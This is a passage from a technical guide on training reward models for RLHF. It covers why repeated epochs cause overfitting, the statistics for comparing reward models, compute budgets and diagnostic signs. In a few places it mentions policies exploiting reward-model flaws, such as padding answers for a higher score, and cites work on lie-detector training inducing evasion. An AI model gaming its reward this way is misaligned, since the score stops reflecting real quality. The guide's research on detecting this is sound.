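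Raychev and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter policy with the fully trained thinking judge and another with the same model before any judge training. The policy with the trained judge reached a much higher peak, at 803 Elo points, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy with the untrained judge. For the answer-only judge, training helped throughout, and the policy peaked at 961 with the trained version and 476 with the untrained one. Training a judge on these labels therefore doesn't always cause a decline. But the two judges differ in both training method and format, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the decline under the thinking judge.

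## Why a second pass can overfit

A second epoch improved some of the reward models in these experiments and slightly harmed others, while *Command A* reports a collapse. An explanation therefore has to cover both when and why overfitting happens. Researchers have proposed several, and more than one may be right. They differ mainly in whether held-out accuracy should worsen along with held-out loss, and in how a developer could prevent the damage.

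### One noisy label per pair

Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair, although people often disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a reward model scores A higher than B by a gap g. Averaged over new judges, its Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

−0.7 · log σ(g) − 0.3 · log σ(−g) = log(1 + exp(−g)) + 0.3 · g

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.7, at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the training data contain only one person's choice. If that person chose A, the training loss on the pair is log(1 + exp(−g)), which keeps falling as the gap grows.

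| Gap | Training loss if the label is A | Expected loss with new judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.51 |

At a gap of 3, the reward model gives a probability of 95% to a choice that only 70% of people would make. Its expected loss is 0.95, well above the 0.69 of a model that scores every answer the same. It still ranks A above B, so its accuracy is 70%, the same as at a gap of 0.85.

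In the first epoch, labels from dissenting judges limit the score gaps. At a gap of 3, a label for the less popular answer pushes the weights about 20 times as hard as a label for the popular one. Because every pair is new, the network can adjust only by narrowing its gaps in general. In a second epoch, a network that has retained something about individual pairs can widen each gap in the direction of that pair's own label, so the dissenting labels no longer limit the gaps.

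If overconfidence were the only problem, held-out loss would rise while held-out accuracy stayed level. Dividing all the scores by a suitable constant would repair the loss, since a gap of 3 divided by 3.5 is close to the ideal 0.85. When Zhu and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries, extra epochs hardly lowered held-out accuracy, which fits this explanation. On the Anthropic dialogues, however, accuracy dropped significantly, so something besides overconfidence must be involved there.

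Softer labels should also help, because a target below 100% makes the best reward gap finite. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* tests a simple version, label smoothing, which treats every label as 90% certain. The best gap is then log 9, or about 2.2. Smoothing changed the RewardBench score by between −3.4 and +3.9 points, depending on the starting checkpoint and the amount of data. It also did not prevent over-optimization when policies were trained against the reward model. But the reward models were trained with LoRA for two epochs, and the ordinary ones had not overfitted in that setting, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether smoothing helps when a second epoch is harmful.

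Cohere's recipe in *Command A* uses soft labels, with a target of 0.5 for reliable ties and 0.999 for the most trusted preferences. If the models that collapsed were trained on those labels, overconfidence from hard labels can't have caused the collapse, but the paper doesn't specify which labels they were trained on.

### Rarely compared answers

Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the way the Bradley–Terry loss handles answers that appear in few comparisons. Their analysis replaces the neural network with a separate adjustable score for each answer. In their example, three answers have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once.

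The thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2 give a good estimate of the gap between their scores. Answers 1 and 3 are compared only once, and answer 3 has a 27% chance of winning. Whichever answer wins, the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the loser's. Training to completion therefore gives answer 3 the highest score 27% of the time, and a policy trained on these scores then learns to give a bad answer.

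Zhu and colleagues prove this formally. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem in which the expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. That figure comes from multiplying the chance that the rare comparison occurs exactly once (at least 0.36) by the chance that the worse answer wins it (at least 0.26). As the number of rare answers grows, the probability of at least one such failure approaches 1.

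The same setting shows why stopping early can help. If all scores start equal, one gradient step moves each answer's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 in 731 of their thousand comparisons and loses its only comparison with answer 3. Wins minus losses are then 461 for answer 1, −462 for answer 2 and 1 for answer 3. Answer 1 gets the highest score despite losing to answer 3, because a single comparison can't move a score very far in one step. An epoch of reward model training consists of hundreds of steps, though, so this is only an analogy for stopping after one epoch.

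As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels during training. A pair's label starts at 1 if people preferred the first answer and at 0 if they preferred the second. After each epoch, the new label is

(1 − w) · old label + w · σ(score of first answer − score of second answer)

The language model experiments use w = 0.7. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the score gap that minimises the loss for that pair becomes 0.94 instead of infinity. In the simplified setting, with suitable step sizes, frequently compared answers reach roughly the right scores before their labels change much. The labels for rare comparisons drift towards 0.5 first, so the scores stay close to where they started.

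The method still depends on stopping at some point, because its scores can settle permanently only when they are all equal. Zhu and colleagues also devised a version that can settle at the true scores, but it did worse in preliminary experiments and overfitted.

In the main experiment on iterative data smoothing, ordinary training overfitted after one to two epochs at all three model sizes (125 million to 3 billion parameters). With smoothing, held-out loss kept falling until it levelled off. Both methods used 128 pairs per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The larger reward models improved more after the first epoch, possibly because they estimated the new labels more accurately.

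These curves show that softer labels can prevent overfitting, but they don't show that rare answers caused the overfitting. The labels were drawn at random based on another reward model's scores, so the data also had the noise that makes a reward model overconfident. Softer labels would help with that too. Zhu and colleagues also found it useful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which by itself limits how far the held-out loss can rise.

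It is also unclear what counts as a rare answer in real data, where almost every text is unique. The network shares its weights across all answers, so the nearest equivalent is probably a rare kind of answer, such as code in an obscure programming language. If rare kinds of answers cause the overfitting, it should worsen predictions most on unusual held-out pairs. The published curves average over all pairs, so they can't show whether this happens.

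### Repetition within one epoch

A dataset made from rankings can repeat the same text many times in a single epoch. When a labeller ranks K answers, each appears in K − 1 pairs, or eight pairs if K is nine. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit.

The pairs from one ranking also contain much of the same information. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine answers, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half as much as 36 independent yes-or-no labels could. A labeller who badly misjudges one answer can mislabel all eight pairs that include it, and all eight labels then push that answer's score in the same wrong direction.

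Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch. The network reads each answer once, and its score enters all K − 1 comparisons in the same update. The loss for the prompt is the average over its pairs:

loss = −( 1 / (K(K−1)/2) ) · Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A prompt with nine answers therefore counts no more than one with four. The method also takes less compute, because the network processes each of the nine answers once instead of eight times. Ouyang and colleagues report that the method stopped the overfitting within the epoch and greatly improved held-out loss and accuracy, although they give no figures. The gain in accuracy suggests that training on shuffled pairs had made the reward model worse at ranking answers, as well as overconfident.

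Batching by prompt may also have reduced the number of updates, to about 520 per epoch. If the earlier version used 64 pairs per batch, an epoch would have taken between 3,100 and 18,700 updates, depending on the number of answers per prompt (K). The paper doesn't give the earlier batch size, so the overfitting could have come from too many updates at the same learning rate. Testing this would require varying K while holding the number of updates fixed.

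Hidden repetition, where an answer appears in several pairs within one epoch, doesn't explain the one-epoch rule. InstructGPT's final reward model was trained with all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch, so it processed each answer only once per epoch, yet the paper's appendix still warns that several epochs quickly lead to overfitting. Hidden repetition does suggest that epochs are a poor measure of how often a model processes each answer. A model processes each answer twice in two epochs over a dataset with one pair per prompt, but eight times in a single epoch over shuffled pairs from rankings of nine answers.

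### The learning rate and its schedule

The learning rate schedule can make a second epoch look more useful than it is. In a run planned for two epochs, the learning rate is still well above its final value after the first. Lowering it lets the weights settle, which usually lowers the loss, so some of the improvement during the second epoch would have happened without repeating any data.

The learning rate schedule can also make a second epoch look worse. The model starts repeating pairs while the learning rate is still above half its peak, so memorizing a label changes the weights more than it would at a low rate. If held-out loss rises at that point, a developer can't tell from the loss curve alone whether repetition or the high learning rate caused it.

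*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one attempt to separate the two, though not with a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one task for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with a run whose rate decayed. Held-out loss was almost the same, at 0.13 for the constant rate and 0.14 for the decaying one. But the constant-rate model scored only 0.15 on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the other model, and it also did worse on the task itself. The sustained high rate made the model worse in ways that held-out loss didn't show. The researchers treat this single run as only an indication.

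In theory, the learning rate should matter more once the data repeat. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) studies a simple training method that makes one update per example with a fixed step size η, the learning rate. During the first pass, each example is new, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true loss. In later passes, the weights already depend on the example, so the usual guarantee no longer applies.

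With n examples, a step size of about 1/√n gives the best possible guarantee after one pass, an excess loss of about 1/√n above the minimum. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst case is of the order of

1/(ηT) + η√T

where T is the total number of updates. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the excess loss after one pass is about 0.01, ignoring constant factors. After a second pass the formula gives about 1.4, which in their setting means that the method may have learned practically nothing useful. A step size 17 times smaller brings the worst case down to about 0.17.

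The proof uses losses designed to make the method fail, so it shows only that a second pass can be ruinous. Those losses are convex and have sharp corners, while the Bradley–Terry loss is smooth and, for a neural network, not convex in the weights. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the smooth case open. Still, the dependence on step size agrees with the RewardBench 2 sweep, where a second epoch helped at low learning rates and hurt at the highest.

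### Room to memorize

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* limits full fine-tuning to one epoch, on the assumption that it memorizes more readily than LoRA.

However, LoRA has enough capacity to store the labels. That paper used corrections of rank 32, which would have 16.8 million adjustable numbers if applied to just two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. The labels of 400,000 pairs contain at most 400,000 bits. If LoRA protects against overfitting, it probably does so by making some changes to the network harder to learn.

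Two other recipes trained LoRA reward models with a rank of 256 for more than one epoch. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used four epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) cut the number of epochs to two to save compute, because the reward model seemed to have mostly stopped improving by then. According to the later paper, a rank this high should behave like full fine-tuning. If so, the low learning rate is a more likely reason than limited capacity for the extra epochs being safe.

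Evidence from supervised fine-tuning is also mixed. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task, but neither method was consistently better at preserving the IFEval score.

The new scoring layer starts with random weights, so gradients that pass through it early in training can also distort what the network learned in pretraining. *Regularizing Hidden States* found that, with only 8,000 training pairs, a reward model with a frozen network and a trainable scoring head reached 68.8% accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 65.1% for an ordinary reward model. With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary model led by 73.4% to 66.4%. This distortion could weaken a reward model trained on little data, but it should begin in the first epoch, so it doesn't explain why a second would be harmful.

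### Why supervised fine-tuning tolerates more epochs

Ouyang and colleagues got better SFT models by training for 16 epochs, even though held-out loss showed overfitting. This may be partly because held-out loss for an SFT model depends on how probable the model makes a labeller's exact words. Most prompts have many good answers, so a model that has become confident in its own wording can have a high loss and still write well.

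A reward model has less of this freedom because the developer uses its scores directly, and a policy trained on those scores will exploit any answers they overrate. Each preference pair also provides only one yes-or-no label, while a 200-token example answer gives an SFT model 200 predictions to learn from. An SFT model may therefore have more left to learn from later passes over the same data. But the two kinds of training differ in so many ways that success with 16 epochs of SFT is poor evidence about reward model training.

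### Sudden overfitting in click prediction

The closest parallel to Cohere's collapse comes from advertising, where companies train networks to predict whether a user will click on an item. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) found that Alibaba's models improved throughout the first epoch and abruptly got worse at the start of the second. *The Evolution of Embedding Table Optimization and Multi-Epoch Training in Pinterest Ads* (2025) describes similar drops as "sharp" and "unrecoverable", and *Mitigating Early Training Collapse in CTR Models* (2026) shows that the problem persists.

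These models identify users and items by ID numbers. An embedding layer stores a short list of learned numbers for each ID, and several more layers combine these numbers into a prediction. Most IDs are rare. Zhang and colleagues' main dataset had 10 million examples and 22 million different IDs, and each advertised item appeared only 11 times on average.

Leaving out the IDs of individual items removed the sudden drop but made the model less accurate overall. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, didn't show the drop either. Fast optimizers and high learning rates made it more likely. The number of parameters, batch size, weight decay and dropout had no clear effect, which counts against a simple explanation based on capacity.

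Zhang and colleagues suggest that during the first epoch, the embeddings of rare IDs come to encode the labels of the few examples in which they appear. When those examples return in the second epoch, their embeddings predict the labels unusually well, and the upper layers quickly come to depend on them. The embeddings don't predict the labels of new examples as well, so test performance drops.

Their measurements support this. At the start of the second epoch, the embeddings of clicked and unclicked examples suddenly became easier to tell apart in the training data, but not in the test data. Updates to the upper layers also grew sharply, and freezing those layers after the first epoch reduced the drop. But lowering the learning rate in the second epoch brought no significant gain over stopping after one.

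Later work attributes more of the overfitting to the embeddings. *Multi-Epoch learning with Data Augmentation for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) resets them to random values before each epoch, so the other layers can train for longer with little overfitting. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, write that the fundamental cause is still unclear and argue that the embeddings of rare IDs grow too large. They prevent the drop in performance by shrinking an embedding more strongly the longer its ID has been absent from the data.

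A reward model has no item IDs, and common tokens recur thousands of times in its training data. But a whole answer is usually unique, and a large network may recognize one it has seen before. The hidden state at the answer's last token could then act like the embedding of a rare ID. If so, held-out accuracy should drop right at the start of the second epoch. As training pairs repeat, their chosen and rejected answers should also become easier to separate by their hidden states, while those in held-out pairs should not. A developer could measure both effects. Cohere's report also attributes the collapse to memorization, but it has no curve showing when the collapse began.

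### Results that remain unexplained

The five-epoch reward models in *A Long Way to Go* gave nearly equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs. If a wider gap between the scores lowers the loss on every noisy label, those gaps should have kept growing. A low learning rate might have kept them small, but none of the explanations predicts which datasets would be affected so little.

It is also unclear why the collapse at Cohere was so severe. If it happened on a dataset close in size to the 4 million pairs of Cohere's first training stage, that dataset should have been harder to memorize than the much smaller ones on which other groups saw mild overfitting or none. Sudden drops in performance are typical of click models, but there they seem to depend on rare IDs that ordinary text doesn't have.

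These explanations also don't account for what happens to the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with clear signs of overtraining could still produce good policies with PPO. Zhu and colleagues found almost the reverse on the Reddit summaries, where their two training methods gave reward models with similar held-out loss and accuracy but policies that differed significantly in true reward. They used the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss for each method, so the ordinary reward model produced a worse policy even though it had not yet overfitted by that measure.

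## How to test these choices in one's own training run

A developer whose data or policy differs from those in the published experiments may want to repeat the comparison. A small team can split the data, train a grid of reward models, compare them on held-out pairs, shortlist a few by best-of-N sampling, and train policies with those. Policy runs take far more compute than reward model runs, so much of the planning is deciding which reward models to use for policy training.

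### Splitting the data

The developer should assign whole prompts, rather than individual pairs, to the training or held-out set. Suppose each prompt has four ranked answers, and therefore six pairs, and the developer holds out a random tenth of all pairs. Each answer in a held-out pair also appears in two other pairs, and there is only a 1% chance that both of those are held out. The reward model has therefore trained on both answers in about 98% of held-out pairs. The training pairs may even imply which answer is preferred, since A over C and C over B together imply A over B. Memorizing answers in a second epoch would therefore raise held-out accuracy even if the model got no better at judging answers to new prompts.

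Prompts that differ only in wording cause the same problem, so near-duplicates belong on the same side of the split. It also helps to divide the held-out prompts into a validation set for choosing learning rates and a test set for the final comparison.

### Training the grid

Every reward model in the grid should train on the same pairs, and preferably on all of them. Malik and colleagues found that training on subsamples of their two preference datasets lowered performance. The best starting checkpoint may also depend on the amount of data, so the one that does best in a pilot on a tenth of the pairs might not do best on the full set.

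The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each combination of starting checkpoint, size and epoch count, because a second epoch can help at one rate and hurt at another. Three rates, each double the last, are enough if the middle one does best. If the lowest or highest does best, the test needs another rate beyond it. Doubling the rate also lets the developer compare two epochs at one rate with one epoch at twice that rate, a comparison missing from the RewardBench 2 sweep.

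Each epoch count also needs its own run, with a learning-rate schedule that ends when the run does, because a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run is not a fair substitute.

For every run, the developer should record held-out loss, accuracy and calibration. To check calibration, the developer can group the held-out pairs by the probability the reward model gives to the answer it scores higher, then count how often that answer matches the preference label. A model that is right on only 75% of the pairs where it gave a probability of 90% is overconfident. The developer can then divide all the scores by a constant, chosen to give the lowest validation loss. If the two-epoch model matches the one-epoch model after this correction, the second epoch mainly inflated the gaps between scores. If it is still worse, something other than overconfidence has gone wrong.

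### How many pairs and seeds

Accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, that comes to about 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. To detect a difference d between two reward models tested on separate sets of pairs, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 2 points, this gives about 8,200 pairs per model.

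Testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer. A pair that both models rank correctly, or both wrongly, says nothing about which is more accurate, so only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on a share q of the pairs, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − d²) / d²

Two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 42% of pairs, and the formula would again give about 8,200. But reward models trained on the same data share many of their errors, so q should be much lower. The table shows how many pairs each test needs.

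| Difference in accuracy | Separate pairs, per model | Same pairs, 15% disagreement | Same pairs, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32,900 | 11,800 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| 3 points | 3,700 | 1,300 | 900 |

The paired calculation is called McNemar's test. Suppose two models disagree on 450 of 3,000 pairs, and one is right on 255 of these and the other on 195. Their accuracies differ by 2 points, and 450 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven only about one time in 200.

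These figures assume one pair per prompt. With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, 3,000 pairs contain as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The developer can allow for this by bootstrapping, recalculating the difference many times on random resamples of whole prompts with all their pairs.

The same arithmetic applies to published effects of 1 to 3 points. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts and gives its six domains equal weight. For the best reward model in its epoch sweep, the average score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, counting each ties question as right or wrong. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.9 points if their errors are independent. The sweep's two largest gains from a second epoch, 2.9 and 3.5 points, are 1.5 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. If the models disagreed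 half as often as independent ones would, the gains would be 2.2 and 2.6 standard errors.

A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In each of Malik and colleagues' two pairs of identical runs, the scores differed by about a point, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points per run. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about two seeds per setting, and a 1-point difference takes seven or eight. An estimate from four runs is very rough, so three seeds is a sensible minimum even for a 2-point difference.

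The best score among many runs also overstates how good that run's setting is. If twelve settings were equally good and each had one run, the best would still score about 1.1 points above the average by luck. A developer should therefore retrain the top settings with new seeds and leave the original runs out of the final comparison.

### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

Even a precise measurement of accuracy can't settle the choice, because accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

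share of gain = (true score with the substitute − starting score) / (true score with the judge itself − starting score)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. In PPO, the most accurate substitute did about as well as one that always produced the second-best of the nine policies. The ten reward models differed mainly in label noise. In a grid that varies starting checkpoints and sizes, accuracy can be misleading in more ways, so the correlation could well be lower.

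Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would predict if a reward model's only fault were independent, normally distributed noise. In that case

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores for answers to the same prompt. The improvement from best-of-N is proportional to ρ. Raising accuracy from 70% to 72% raises ρ from 0.59 to 0.64, so best-of-N would improve the answers by about 8% more. Real reward models have other faults, and some of the results were far from this curve. With one judge, the true score hardly fell as N grew. With another, it clearly declined for nearly all the substitutes, including some with similar accuracy.

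In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine published reward models using human votes instead of a simulated judge. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned the scores into preference pairs, used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, and collected 12,190 votes on the results from Chatbot Arena users. The trained copies had ratings between 1172 and 1216, and four of the nine scored slightly below the original model's 1178.

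Accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best among the measures compared, with a correlation of 0.77. That figure comes from only nine models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, so a developer should check for weak categories before choosing the model with the highest average.

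Both studies support using accuracy to discard poor reward models, but not to choose between good ones. Raychev and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that accuracy can be a poor predictor. The PPO results in RewardBench 2 are consistent with this. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, accuracy on stored answers had a correlation of −0.51 with the policy's true improvement, partly because the experiment included an artificial low-variance reward model.

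Including more answers per prompt in the test set helps a little. When Wen and colleagues used five instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Taking the answers from the policy didn't consistently help. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06, so it is better for diagnosing overfitting than for choosing a reward model.

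### Shortlisting and training policies

Best-of-N sampling is a next step that takes little compute. The developer samples 16 or 32 answers per prompt from the starting policy once, then uses each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from the same set. The task needs a reliable measure of quality, such as unit tests for code or known answers for mathematics.

The answers also have to vary in quality. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate theirs because stronger models got too many answers right for the choice among them to matter. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

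Plotting answer quality against N, the number of candidate answers the reward model chooses from, can reveal over-optimization earlier than recording one score. On a programming test, Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse answers as N grew.

The shortlist should contain the best-of-N winner and the best reward model that started from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, even if that one is less accurate. In RewardBench 2, a shortlist based on best-of-N alone would have contained only the Llama-based reward models, which did badly in PPO. If one reward model meets both criteria, the runner-up can fill the other place.

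The developer then trains policies with both reward models, using the same prompts and the algorithm planned for the final run, because the algorithm could change which reward model gives the better policy. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model gave a policy rated 1204, while the 20-billion one gave 1173. In the PPO experiment in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the larger of the two did better with both Qwen policies. Rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread also helps, because a given KL penalty β then has about the same strength in every run.

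Each reward model training setup needs at least about three policy runs, each using a reward model trained with a different seed. In RewardBench 2, policies from identically trained reward models differed by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in another. That implies a standard deviation of almost 0.8, so three runs per setup can detect a difference of about 2 points, while detecting a 1-point difference would require nine or ten.

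If the task has no checkable answers, an independent judge should compare the finished policies. Raychev and colleagues tried this on two pairs of creative-writing policies. In each pair, one policy was trained with an answer-only judge and the other with a thinking judge. Their gold judge's ratings implied that it would prefer the answer-only policy's stories 69% of the time in one pair and 82% in the other. The much larger Qwen3-235B preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons. These results show how much a ranking can depend on the judge, but not which judge was right, because the second judge was another Qwen model with a different rubric.

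Eighty comparisons were also too few. Detecting a 60% win rate with 80% power takes about 200 comparisons, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780.

### What the test costs

According to Malik and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per epoch on Nvidia H100s. Each PPO run used 16 of these GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. The table applies these figures to two designs with reward models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, assuming training compute is proportional to model size.

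| | Full grid | Reduced grid |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoints | 3 at each size | 3 at 8B, 1 at 3B |
| Epochs | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, plus 2 for the best 8B start |
| Learning rates | 3 | 3 |
| Seeds | 3 throughout | 1 at first, then 3 new ones for four finalists |
| Reward models trained | 162 | 27 |
| GPU-hours for reward models | 14,256 | 1,872 |
| Policy runs | 54 | 6 |
| GPU-hours for policies | 41,472 | 4,608 |
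| Total GPU-hours | 55,728 | 6,480 |

Testing the full grid means training policies for all 18 combinations of starting checkpoint, size and epoch count, each at its best learning rate and with three seeds. That would take about as much compute as the whole RewardBench 2 project, which used 55,000 GPU-hours.

In the reduced grid, the developer first trains 8-billion-parameter models from all three starting checkpoints for one epoch at each of the three learning rates, which takes 576 GPU-hours. Training three 3-billion-parameter models adds 72 GPU-hours. Training the 8-billion-parameter model from the best starting checkpoint for two epochs at all three rates takes another 384. The developer then retrains four configurations with new seeds: the best checkpoint trained for one epoch, the same checkpoint trained for two, the runner-up checkpoint, and the smaller model. If the policy's own SFT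 checkpoint did not place first or second in the screening, it should replace the runner-up. These twelve runs take 840 GPU-hours. The developer then uses reward models from two of the four configurations in six policy runs.

With one run per setting, the reduced grid can't reliably separate starting checkpoints that differ by a point. It also includes a second epoch for only one checkpoint, so it would miss another that learns slowly but ends up better. A developer who only needs best-of-N sampling can skip the policy runs and use that compute for more seeds.

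Malik and colleagues report 1,280 GPU-hours for each of their 70-billion-parameter reward models. Replacing the six 3-billion-parameter models in the reduced grid with models of that size would take 7,680 GPU-hours, more than everything else in the design combined.

### Failure signs

Some problems show up only in training records or in samples of the policy's answers. The table lists common signs, their likely causes and what to try next.

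| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises but accuracy holds | Overconfident scores | Divide the scores by a constant fitted on validation pairs |
| Loss and accuracy both get worse | Learning rate too high or too many epochs | Lower the rate, or train for fewer epochs |
| Answers grow longer as the policy's score rises | Reward model favours length | Have a judge compare answers of similar length |
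| Policy's score rises but an independent judge's does not | Over-optimization | Use an earlier checkpoint, a larger β or fresh labels |
| Nearly equal scores across a policy's answers to one prompt | Reward model can't tell these answers apart | Add training pairs sampled from the policy |
| Good best-of-N results but little gain from PPO | Mismatch in lineage, prompts or chat template | Check the template first, then try the policy's SFT checkpoint as the start |

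A policy that starts by writing two-line replies may improve by writing longer ones. To check, the developer can compare answers of about the same length from early and late in training. If the late ones are no better, the policy has probably learned mainly to write more.

If a judge's ratings stay flat while the policy's reward model score rises, the judge may also have missed a real improvement. Before blaming the reward model, the developer should read a few dozen of the answers on which the judge and the reward model disagree. This can also reveal repetition from one answer to the next.

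To check for nearly equal scores, the developer can sample about ten answers per prompt from the starting policy and calculate the share of total score variance that lies within prompts. No known threshold separates good values from bad, so the share is only useful for comparing candidates. In the Pythia experiment, the true judge had a lower share (0.26) than any of the five reward models trained on its labels. For the first couple of epochs, training directly against that judge improved the policy more slowly than training against one of those reward models.
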